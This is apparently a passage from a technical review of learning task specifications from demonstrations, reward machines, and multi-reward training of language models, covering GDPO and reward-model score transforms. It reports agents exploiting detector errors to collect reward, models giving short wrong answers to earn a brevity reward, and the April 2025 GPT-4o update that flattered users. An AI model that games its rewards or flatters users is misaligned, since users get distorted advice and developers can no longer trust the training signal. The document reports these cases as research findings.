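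The algorithm arranges the candidates in a network, from a condition that no run satisfies to one that every run satisfies, with links from stricter conditions to looser ones. Starting from the strict end, it calculates q for a candidate only if it covers more demonstrations than every stricter candidate linked directly to it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on the coloured grid. The robot already had the condition "recharge and avoid lava", and a human operator gave five demonstrations to teach it the drying rule. A short grammar over the four colours generated 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search calculated q for 172 of them, or about 18%, and took about 95 seconds. The condition with the highest score was exactly the drying rule.

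They also confirmed that the robot could satisfy both conditions at once, including on the changed map, where the learned numerical reward had sent it through lava.

The experiment did not combine two separately learned conditions, because the engineers had programmed the first one. Each of the 930 candidates included it during the search. The result shows that a robot can learn a missing rule when it is given the rest of the task.

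### Demonstrations affected by chance

The 2018 formula can give misleading results when a demonstrator is unlucky, because it treats all failed runs alike, whether the robot walked into lava on purpose or the wind blew it there. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives an example in which a robot is clearly heading for a yellow tile and trying to avoid red ones, but slips and fails. Under the 2018 formula, the true task came out as less likely than either of its halves or no task at all.

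Their version judges each action by what the robot knew at the time. The calculation starts at the end of the run, where success is worth θ and failure is worth 0, and works backward. It averages values over random outcomes and takes a soft maximum over the robot's choices. The higher an action's value, the more likely the robot is to take it. In the example, this made the true task more than three times as likely as either half of it or no task.

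The reward scale also doesn't affect the outcome of learning. The method adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the demonstrator's, so multiplying the reward for success by ten would make θ ten times smaller. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that almost any two numbers for success and failure lead to the same result.

A naive version of this calculation would consider every possible history. With four moves and two possible outcomes for each, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories of ten steps. The method merges histories when the differences between them don't affect what can happen next, so the size of the problem grows at most linearly with the length of the run.

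They tested the method on six demonstrations of the full grid task. In one, the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off before time ran out. The table gives the logarithm of how much more likely the demonstrations are under each condition than under random actions:

| Condition | Log-likelihood compared with random actions |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
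| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | **27** |

The full task is the most likely by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000, despite the failed demonstration. But two of its three parts are less likely on their own than no task at all, probably because a robot that only had to avoid lava would have no reason to go to a charger. An engineer who tested the parts one at a time against demonstrations of the whole task would therefore reject two of them. To learn the parts separately, the engineer would need demonstrations of each part or would have to know the rest of the task already.

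### Searching without a list of candidates

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* replaces the list of candidates with a search over deterministic finite automata, which are simple machines that read the colours one at a time and move between a few states. An automaton for the drying rule needs three states: dry, wet, and recharged while wet. Once it enters the last state, it can't leave.

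The search looks for the automaton with the lowest sum of description length and how surprising the demonstrations would be if that automaton described the task. Penalizing length guards against overfitting, because an automaton that accepts only a few particular runs usually needs a long description.

The search repeatedly proposes a small automaton, predicts how a robot with that task would behave, and looks for places where the demonstrations differ from the prediction. If the current guess is "recharge and avoid lava", it is surprising that a wet robot goes to a brown tile when it could take a shortcut to a yellow one. The search labels the shortcut as a failure and looks for a small automaton that agrees with this label and the earlier ones. After a few such labels, the automaton contains the drying rule.

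When the search was given "recharge and avoid lava" in advance, it found a likely automaton in fewer than six rounds from a single unfinished demonstration. It also learned the task from scratch using two complete demonstrations. The first experiment took about six minutes and the second about nine.

The learned automata included the drying rule but didn't match the true task exactly. They differed from it on some runs, but those differences couldn't show up in the robot's behaviour on this grid within the 15-step limit. No method based on demonstrations alone can avoid this problem. For example, if the task forbids lava but the map has none, the demonstrations contain no evidence of the ban.

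### Asking a language model or a person

A written description can supply some of what the demonstrations leave out. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) gave Mixtral, an open language model, a description of the grid task and used its answers to guide the automaton search. The search queried Mixtral on whether particular sequences of colours, such as blue followed by yellow, were acceptable, and Mixtral could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

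With no questions, the search didn't find an automaton as good as the true one in the rounds allowed. Its results tended to improve with more questions. The "unsure" option also helped. Without it, Mixtral often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know the answer and then gave one anyway, which added features to the automaton that the task didn't have.

The demonstrations were still necessary. Even when the description contained every rule, the search needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. When the researchers asked Mixtral to write the whole automaton itself, the result looked almost random. Mixtral is far weaker than today's models, so this is weak evidence about whether today's models could write one.

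Another option is to ask a person. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that keeps every formula consistent with the answers so far, finds a run on which two of them disagree, and asks a teacher whether that run is acceptable. In one example, a delivery robot has to learn whether each pickup must be followed by a delivery at some point, or by a delivery before the next pickup. The teacher's answer about the run "pickup, pickup, deliver" settles the question, because only the first rule allows it.

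Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 conditions, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every condition. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments that limited what could happen. Correct hints in plain language cut the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints never stopped the learner from identifying a condition, as long as it used them only to decide which candidates to compare first. However, the teacher was a program that always labelled the runs correctly, and the learner knew the approximate length of the formula in advance.

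In the simulated environments, the learner narrowed each condition down to formulas that agree on every run possible in that environment. These formulas may disagree in a different environment, such as another building, and the learner cannot find out which is right by asking questions about the first.

### Is the combination safe?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to recombine sub-tasks safely. By definition, any run that satisfies "A and B" satisfies both, which no weighted sum can guarantee. But such a run may not exist, the robot may not be able to produce one reliably, and A and B may not be what people wanted. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that plan from instructions translated into temporal logic. Their plans are correct only relative to the translation, the matching of its terms to real objects, and the model of what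 the robot's actions do.

Two sensible conditions can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the robot must avoid lava and must dry off before recharging, but it starts in water and the only drying tile is surrounded by lava. It can't recharge without breaking one of the rules. Every run then scores 0, so the score can't be used to choose between runs. A planner can at least detect the conflict before the robot moves, whereas a robot with a weighted sum would break whichever rule had the smaller penalty.

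Learning can also create conflicts that weren't in the original tasks. Suppose the operator never enters the water while demonstrating the drying rule. "Never touch water" implies the drying rule, because a robot that stays dry can't recharge while wet. Random actions satisfy "never touch water" less often than the drying rule, so it gets the higher score, and the robot would learn to stay out of water altogether. This would do no harm until someone added a second sub-task that requires entering water, such as fetching a ball from a pool. The robot then couldn't satisfy both. To prevent this, the operator has to demonstrate what the rule permits as well as what it forbids.

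Chance is a further problem, because two conditions that are each easy to satisfy may be hard to satisfy together. In this made-up example, a robot can take one of two paths on a windy day:

| Path | Reaches the charger | Stays off the lava | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 60% | **58%** |
| Long | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The robot could satisfy either condition at least 95% of the time if that were its only goal, but it can satisfy both only 58% of the time. To reach 58%, it has to take the short path and touch lava on 40% of its runs. Most people would probably prefer the long path, where the worst outcome is a flat battery. But in a yes-or-no task, running out of battery and touching lava are equal failures. The designer sets no weights when combining the conditions, but the combination still implies a trade-off between them.

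For the same reason, the combined condition gives a robot that has already failed no incentive to avoid lava for the rest of the run. Once it has recharged while wet, no later action can make the run a success. A designer can deal with both problems by putting lava avoidance strictly first or by limiting the probability of touching lava, but must then choose tolerances and limits again.

### Preferences between acceptable runs

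A yes-or-no condition treats all successful runs as equally good, even if people would prefer some to others. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) captures some of these preferences by learning an automaton with probabilities. In the paper's example, an underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral. If most demonstrations visit the wreck first, the automaton gives that order a higher probability, which the robot treats as a preference.

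The engineer supplies the safety rules, and the learning algorithm enforces them throughout, so the automaton never accepts an unsafe run. A planner then finds strategies that complete the task and obey the safety rules whatever the fish do, as long as the model of the surroundings is right. The strategies differ in how they balance following the demonstrators' preferences against saving energy, so someone still has to choose one.

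Watanabe and colleagues report that this worked on several robots and tasks, which is broader evidence than a test on one coloured grid. They also criticise the 2018 search as slow because there are so many possible formulas.

### Features the robot has to be given

In all the grid experiments, the robot could already recognise the four colours, so it had to learn how they mattered but not which features to look at. *LATMOS* (2025) criticises task models based on temporal logic and automata for relying on people to define such features. Without a feature for brown tiles, the robot could not have expressed the drying rule in terms of them.

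In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the features and the task together using reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as the agent makes progress. In one test, an expert robot on a 4 by 4 grid repeatedly collected items from one tile and delivered them to another while avoiding a danger zone. The algorithm identified the pickup, delivery and danger tiles from the robot's positions and action probabilities. The 12 solutions it found differed only in the names of their parts.

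This required knowing how likely the expert was to take each action after every possible history of up to nine steps. On another grid of the same size, histories of that length produced 414 million pairs that the solution had to tell apart. Choosing only the most informative histories reduced the number of pairs to 292,000. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation, not a complete practical solution.

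Things to avoid can be especially hard to identify, even when the features are known. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, an earlier paper by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. The expert acted at random after either finishing or failing the task, so its behaviour was the same in both cases, and more than 1,000 different reward machines fitted it. A machine with three states also fitted, although the true one had four, so choosing the simplest machine would have given the wrong task.

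## How can an agent be trained on sub-tasks that must be done in order?

Even with the right rule for a task, whether a person wrote it or a program inferred it from demonstrations, an agent may still have to learn how to follow it. When the sub-tasks must be done in order, engineers often train the agent with a reward machine, an automaton that rewards the agent for progress. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 and developed it further in *Reward Machines* (2020).

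### A reward machine for the grid

A reward machine has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state. At each step, it receives a list of the events the agent has just detected, such as touching a blue tile. The current state and the events determine the next state and the reward. Some machines also have end states, which stop the run.

The grid robot has to reach a yellow tile, stay off red ones, and dry off on brown if it has been on blue. A machine for this task needs two working states, "dry" and "wet", and two end states, "done" and "failed". The robot starts dry.

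| State | Tile | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Blue | Wet | 0 |
| Dry | Yellow | Done | 1 |
| Wet | Brown | Dry | 0 |
| Wet | Yellow | Failed | 0 |
| Dry or wet | Red | Failed | 0 |

Any other tile leaves the state unchanged and pays nothing.

The machine's state supplies the memory that the drying rule needs, so the reward is Markovian if the robot observes that state along with its position. A grid with 100 tiles then has 200 combinations of tile and working state, and any standard learning algorithm can run on them.

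The algorithm can also update several Q-values from one step. Suppose a wet robot steps onto a yellow tile and fails. Under the machine's rules, the same move would have given a dry robot a reward of 1, so the algorithm can update the Q-value for a dry robot too. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy if the agent stores its Q-values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

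A reward machine has a fixed amount of memory. With enough states it can count to ten, but it can't check whether the robot has visited as many brown tiles as blue ones when the number of visits is unlimited.

### Joining two machines

Two machines can run side by side as one combined machine, where each state is a pair made of one state from each machine. As a condition on whole runs, "recharge and avoid lava" needs three states: not yet recharged, recharged, and touched lava. The drying rule also needs three, so the combination has at most nine. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the product of the machines' sizes as the general limit. Ten conditions with three states each could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

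In their construction, each condition has its own reward, and the combined machine gives the sum of the rewards for the conditions that hold. This brings back the problem of reward scales. In a made-up example, a wet robot is two steps from a charger, or twelve if it dries off first. Recharging gives a reward of 1, recharging while dry adds another 1, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the charger is worth 0.9, and drying off first is worth 0.9¹¹ × 2 = 0.63, so the robot recharges wet. If the second reward were 2, drying off first would be worth 0.94, and the robot would do that.

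A designer who wants both conditions met can instead give a single reward only when both machines are in a successful state. Recharging while wet then brings no reward, and the size of the reward doesn't affect the agent's choice.

### When the first step spoils the second

Engineers can also train a separate policy for each move between machine states and run the policies in sequence. This can fail because the quickest way to finish one step may be a bad start for the next. Suppose a wet robot can dry off on either of two brown tiles. The nearer one is on an island, and the other is on the shore beside the charger. A policy trained only to reach a brown tile quickly goes to the island. The robot is then dry, but it can't reach the charger without getting wet again.

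A robot that learns Q-values for the whole machine can avoid the island, because the value of each move includes the reward for eventually recharging.

Toro Icarte and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem with a simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points. An agent that learned the task as a whole learned to slow down before the turn and completed about nine laps in the time allowed. An agent with a separate policy for each direction completed about six. It ran at full speed to each point and overshot, because its policies did not account for what came next.

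Separate policies did better than one policy trained on the whole task when the robot had to run past several points in one direction and got its main reward only at the last one. The separate policies reached the end in under 90 steps, while the single policy was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Each separate policy got a reward for reaching its own point, and running fast to one point also gave the robot a good start toward the next.

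### Planning over a graph of sub-tasks

An agent with a separate policy for each sub-task can avoid some dead ends by checking how well the policies work together before it chooses a route. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) does this with DiRL, a method that turns the task into a graph. Each node is a region to reach, and each link is the sub-task of getting safely from one region to another.

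In their main example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It must go to either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then to the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. No path leads directly from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, but the agent can't tell this from the instructions. With made-up success rates, the choice might look like this:

| First room | Reaches first room | Then reaches last room | Does both |
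|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 80% | 90% | **72%** |
| Bottom right | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

An agent that considered only the first step would go to the bottom right. DiRL gives each link a length of −log(probability of success), so adding the lengths along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. It then looks for the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that works outward from the start and always extends the shortest route found so far.

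DiRL trains the policy for a link only when its search has to evaluate that link. Training starts from the states where the earlier policies leave the agent, so each policy is trained on the situations it will face. The probability of completing the whole task is at least the product of the links' success probabilities along the chosen route.

That route may not be the best possible, because Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed costs, and the cost of a link here depends on where the earlier policies end. DiRL also doesn't train the first policy to finish in a useful part of its region, so the robot may still go to the island if the designer treats all brown tiles as one region. If the two brown tiles are listed as alternatives, training can reveal that the next step fails from the island, and DiRL can choose the shore.

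Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a world with sixteen rooms, on five tasks of increasing length. None of the earlier methods they tried could handle more than the two shortest tasks, but DiRL learned good policies for all five. The training needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of links. DiRL also trained a simulated robot arm to grasp a block, lift it and carry it to a target, which the other methods failed to do.

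The method assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. This is easy in a simulator but often not with a real robot. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest rerunning the earlier policies to get back to the right region.

### Sequencing skills without new training

DiRL trains new policies for each task. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using "and", "or" and "not" to combine skills the agent already has, and then putting the combinations in sequence.

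The agent first learns a basic skill for each event, such as reaching a yellow tile. While practising, it also keeps track of events it may later have to avoid, so that it can combine "reach yellow" with "without touching red on the way". When it gets a new task, it plans over the reward machine alone, ignoring the map. For each machine state, it finds the most valuable next event and any events that would make success impossible. It then combines its basic skills to bring about the first and avoid the others. The grid robot would get these two skills:

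- **When dry:** reach yellow without touching red.
- **When wet:** reach brown without touching red or yellow.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that an agent with perfectly learned skills completes the task if the outcome of every action is certain and the agent can bring about every condition in the machine from any state. The agent may not take the shortest route, because each skill is optimal only for its own step.

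The island seems to be an exception to this result. Suppose the robot can reach every colour of tile from anywhere on the grid, as the proof requires. It dries off on the island and sets out for the charger, but its first move puts it back in the water. The nearest brown tile is now the island again, so it turns back and repeats this forever. The stated conditions don't exclude tasks in which starting one sub-task can undo the previous one.

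More training can fix such problems. The combined skills can guide the agent's early attempts while it learns a better policy through ordinary Q-learning, which will reach an optimal policy with enough exploration.

In a grid-world office, the agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 basic skills. Without further training, it performed close to optimally on four tasks, including delivering coffee without breaking any decorations. Ordinary Q-learning had 400,000 steps in each experiment and completely failed to learn the hardest task, which was to deliver all the mail, then bring coffee for as long as people were in the office, then patrol four rooms. Starting Q-learning from the combined skills gave the best results.

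The method also worked in a video game where neural networks had to learn the skills from images. The results were very close to optimal on average, but on the harder tasks small errors in the skills sometimes added up to failure. Random outcomes add a further difficulty. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof showed that when outcomes are random, the best action can depend on the whole set of acceptable goals.

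### Following instructions in temporal logic

Some agents take the instruction as an input. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two ways to build them. Vaezipoor and colleagues, among others, trained policies on automatically generated temporal logic formulas, and the policies could then follow formulas they had not seen in training. Other researchers, including Jackermeier and Abate, trained reusable skills and had a planner choose among them.

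Nearly all of these systems depend on a separate program to detect events correctly. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and admit this is often unrealistic. If the grid robot's sensor misses the water, the machine stays in its "dry" state and rewards the robot for recharging while wet. Even good detectors can be too unreliable for a long task, because their errors add up.

Li and colleagues replace the hand-written detectors with learned ones. They train a neural network on recordings in which every step is labeled with what is true at that moment, such as "the robot is holding the red box", and the network learns to predict those labels. The agent can then use the predictions to update any reward machine built from the labels and calculate its own rewards while it learns the task by trial and error.

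They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, using 350 recordings of a person operating the arm. No recording involved more than one box. The scores are average returns:

| Task | Best recording | Li and colleagues | Each of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold up the red box for as long as possible | 736 | **1,538** | 0 |
| Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | **1.00** | 0 |
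| Reveal the green box if it is in a closed drawer, then lift it | 1 | **0.61** | 0 |

The highest possible return on the last two tasks is 1. The agent learned to handle three boxes in order without any examples of anyone doing so, although it succeeded only about 61% of the time on the third task.

One of the other methods was a policy that took a temporal-logic formula as input and was trained to imitate the same recordings. It failed, so 350 recordings were too few for that approach, but this result doesn't show how it would do with much more data.

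Learned detectors can also make mistakes that the agent learns to exploit. The reward machine defines the task precisely in terms of the labels, but if the network mistakes a nearby box for a held one, the agent can earn rewards without lifting anything. The labels in this test also came from a hand-written program, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people make labelling errors.

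### Rewards that come too rarely

A reward machine that gives reward only at the end of the task leaves an untrained agent very little to learn from. Camacho and colleagues address this with potential-based shaping. They treat the reward machine as a small planning problem, calculate the value of each of its states, and use those values to set the potentials.

For a robot that must deliver coffee without breaking decorations, delivering the coffee is still the best policy, because shaping adds the same amount to the return of every run. With γ at 0.9, that amount is 0.9. A robot that breaks a decoration before it has the coffee gets the 0.9 immediately and the run ends, but a robot that waits forever also gets 0.9 from shaping. A robot that delivers the coffee gets the same 0.9 plus the discounted reward for the delivery.

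Shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but not in a third environment, the only one that required neural networks. Potentials that depend only on the machine's state also help little when the events that change that state are rare. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever open a drawer, so the machine rarely leaves its first state.

Li and colleagues therefore use the recordings to learn how close the robot is to making each label true or false. They take the larger of two such values for "or" and the smaller for "and", then multiply the result by the estimated value of what comes next in the machine. These values are approximate, but using them as potentials doesn't change which policy is best. All three robot-arm scores fell to 0 without this extra signal, and also with potentials based only on the machine's state.

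### Machines that grow too large

Short instructions can produce very large machines. Translating a temporal-logic formula into an automaton takes double-exponential time in the formula's length in the worst case, although Camacho and colleagues point out that existing tools work well in practice.

The number of machine states often grows because a task has many parts that can be done in any order. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects boxes one at a time and takes each to a station. Eight boxes can be collected in 8! = 40,320 orders. Merging machine states that have the same boxes left reduces this to 2⁸ = 256 sets of remaining boxes, but the number still doubles with each added box.

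The CoRM method learns one policy for each place the robot has to reach, so eight boxes and a station require nine policies. It updates the policies for all the remaining boxes at once. To decide which box to collect next, it compares the fewest steps the robot has ever needed to finish the whole task after choosing each one.

Separate policies could make the robot short-sighted again, so the reward for completing a sub-task can depend on the length of the whole run. The reward is 1 if the run matches the shortest so far and usually less if the run is longer. In a world of moving balls, an agent may need to slow down before touching one ball so that it can reach the next quickly. Using a constant reward of 1 instead led to worse policies there.

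Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes, while CoRM handled eight. CoRM also learned fastest in all three environments Levina and colleagues tried. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of sub-tasks, while that of the methods that update every machine state grew exponentially. CoRM still has to store the minimum number of steps for each machine state, and the number of states grows exponentially, but each entry is a single number instead of a set of Q-values for the whole map.

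## What happens when several rewards are added to train a language model?

Language models learn from rewards much as robots do. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually covers the whole answer, so discounting rarely matters, but the scale of each reward still does.

Developers use several rewards because no single score covers everything they want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and that users like. Developers also commonly reward short answers and formats that software can read.

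A program can check a mathematical answer, a format or a length. For qualities like helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

### Scores without a zero point

Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

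If A scores 1 more than B, people prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2.2 more, they prefer it 90% of the time. The formula only compares answers to the same prompt. If we added 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracted 3 from the score of every answer to another, the scores would fit people's choices equally well. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good.

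This arbitrary offset does no harm in a plain sum, because it raises all the answers to a prompt equally. But it gets in the way if a developer wants answers that are good enough on every count, which a plain sum doesn't ensure. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two answers and a reference answer for each quality:

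| | Chance of beating the reference on helpfulness | Chance of beating the reference on harmlessness | Sum of scores above the references | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | **81%** |
| Answer B | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The sums are equal because B's very high score for harmlessness makes up for its poor score for helpfulness.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace each score with

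u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer to the same prompt. The subtraction removes the offset, and σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that people prefer the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the chances, so the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the last column in the table. With a typical training goal, which also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, A gains on B by a factor of 1.8. With the plain sum, it gains nothing.

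The transformation also limits the benefit of a very high score. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. Training on the raw score favours the better answer by a factor of 10, although people would hardly notice the difference. With the transformed score, the factor is 1.01.

Multiplying the chances assumes that, for a given answer, people's judgements of one quality are independent of their judgements of the other. If an answer has a 50% chance of succeeding on each quality, the product is 25%, but the true chance of succeeding on both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness don't provide enough information to determine the true chance.

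Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model, which they hadn't used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training with the transformed sum produced wins more often than training with the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed sum also did better when they used it only to choose the best of up to 191 answers from the original model. Choosing answers this way leaves little room for exploiting errors in the reward models, so the improvement there probably came from combining the scores in a better way.

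Both parts of the transformation were necessary. In a test on only helpfulness, subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and taking the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse.

A person still has to set the trade-off by choosing the references. If the reference for harmlessness is low, most answers soon score above it, and training concentrates on helpfulness. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used a fairly high reference for helpfulness because the best weighted sum had also given helpfulness slightly more weight.

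### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward can upset a balance that worked before. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

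The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than an honest one, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.4. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

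OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account gives no reward weights and no results from removing the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up reward is a plausible but unproven contributor.

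The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But such user trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was based on, so they were poorly suited to catching sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests that do, and that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

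### Normalising each reward before adding

Many developers train language models with an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them and then apply this formula to the total.

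Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, showed that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for using the right format:

| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages if the rewards are added first | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
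| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | **−1.41 and 1.41** |

If two rewards are added before they are normalised, an answer that is better on both gets no more credit than one that is better on only one. GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group of answers to the same prompt and adds the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger.

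GDPO doesn't always distinguish answers that earn different rewards. If one of two answers is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted, both still get an advantage of 0. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would help with three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, but their formula gives all three an advantage of 0 too.

They first tested GDPO on tool use, where the model has to call the right functions with the right inputs. These are averages over five runs:

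| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | **40.9%** | **82.2%** |

In mathematics, the models were rewarded for giving a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The biggest gain in accuracy was on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers.

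Other researchers have had mixed results. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same kind of normalisation for recognising flowers, cars and aircraft in images. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reported that GDPO averaged 42.6% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 33.2% for GRPO. But Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found that the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other in coding tests at three of four model sizes, and that GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

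### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Even with GDPO, the model learned the easier task first. In the mathematics experiment, the smallest model reached nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its reward for correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this in a 7-billion-parameter model by reducing the weight on the length reward.

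Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour. On AIME, the share of over-long answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues say this is because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right.

Reducing the weight of a length reward can also have no effect because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward differs between them. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, and a lower weight shrinks both by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. A short wrong answer is then reinforced as strongly with a weight of 0.25 as with a weight of 1.

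Liu and colleagues then rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct:

| Answer | Total with separate rewards | Total if brevity counts only when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | **0** |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

When correctness and brevity are rewarded separately, the model can earn a point on a hard problem by giving up quickly. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct prevents this, because a wrong answer of any length then earns nothing.

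With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model was still more accurate and much more concise than before training, when it scored 55.4% and went over the limit 85.6% of the time. With GRPO, the same condition raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of over-long answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

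The weights also worked more predictably with the condition in place. Each reduction in the weight on length led to more over-long answers. The condition works somewhat like a strict order of priorities, but the developer still has to decide how many over-long answers to accept in return for higher accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, when training a model to write programs. With GDPO, this reward reduced the share of faulty programs on all four sets of problems, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the programs passed slightly fewer tests on all four, with the largest drop from 48.4% to 45.1%.

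### Normalising changes the weights

Normalising each reward solves the problem of units, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the reward's scale. But it also changes the weights the developer chose. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation among the answers to the same prompt, so a difference of a given size counts for more when the reward varies less.

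This can exaggerate trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares three answers that score 0, 0.5 and 1 with three that score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After normalisation, both groups have advantages of −1, 0 and 1, although the answers in the second group are almost equally good. The same can happen when every answer is correct and they differ only by a small length penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) warns that the model then learns to make its answers slightly shorter when it could be learning to solve harder problems.

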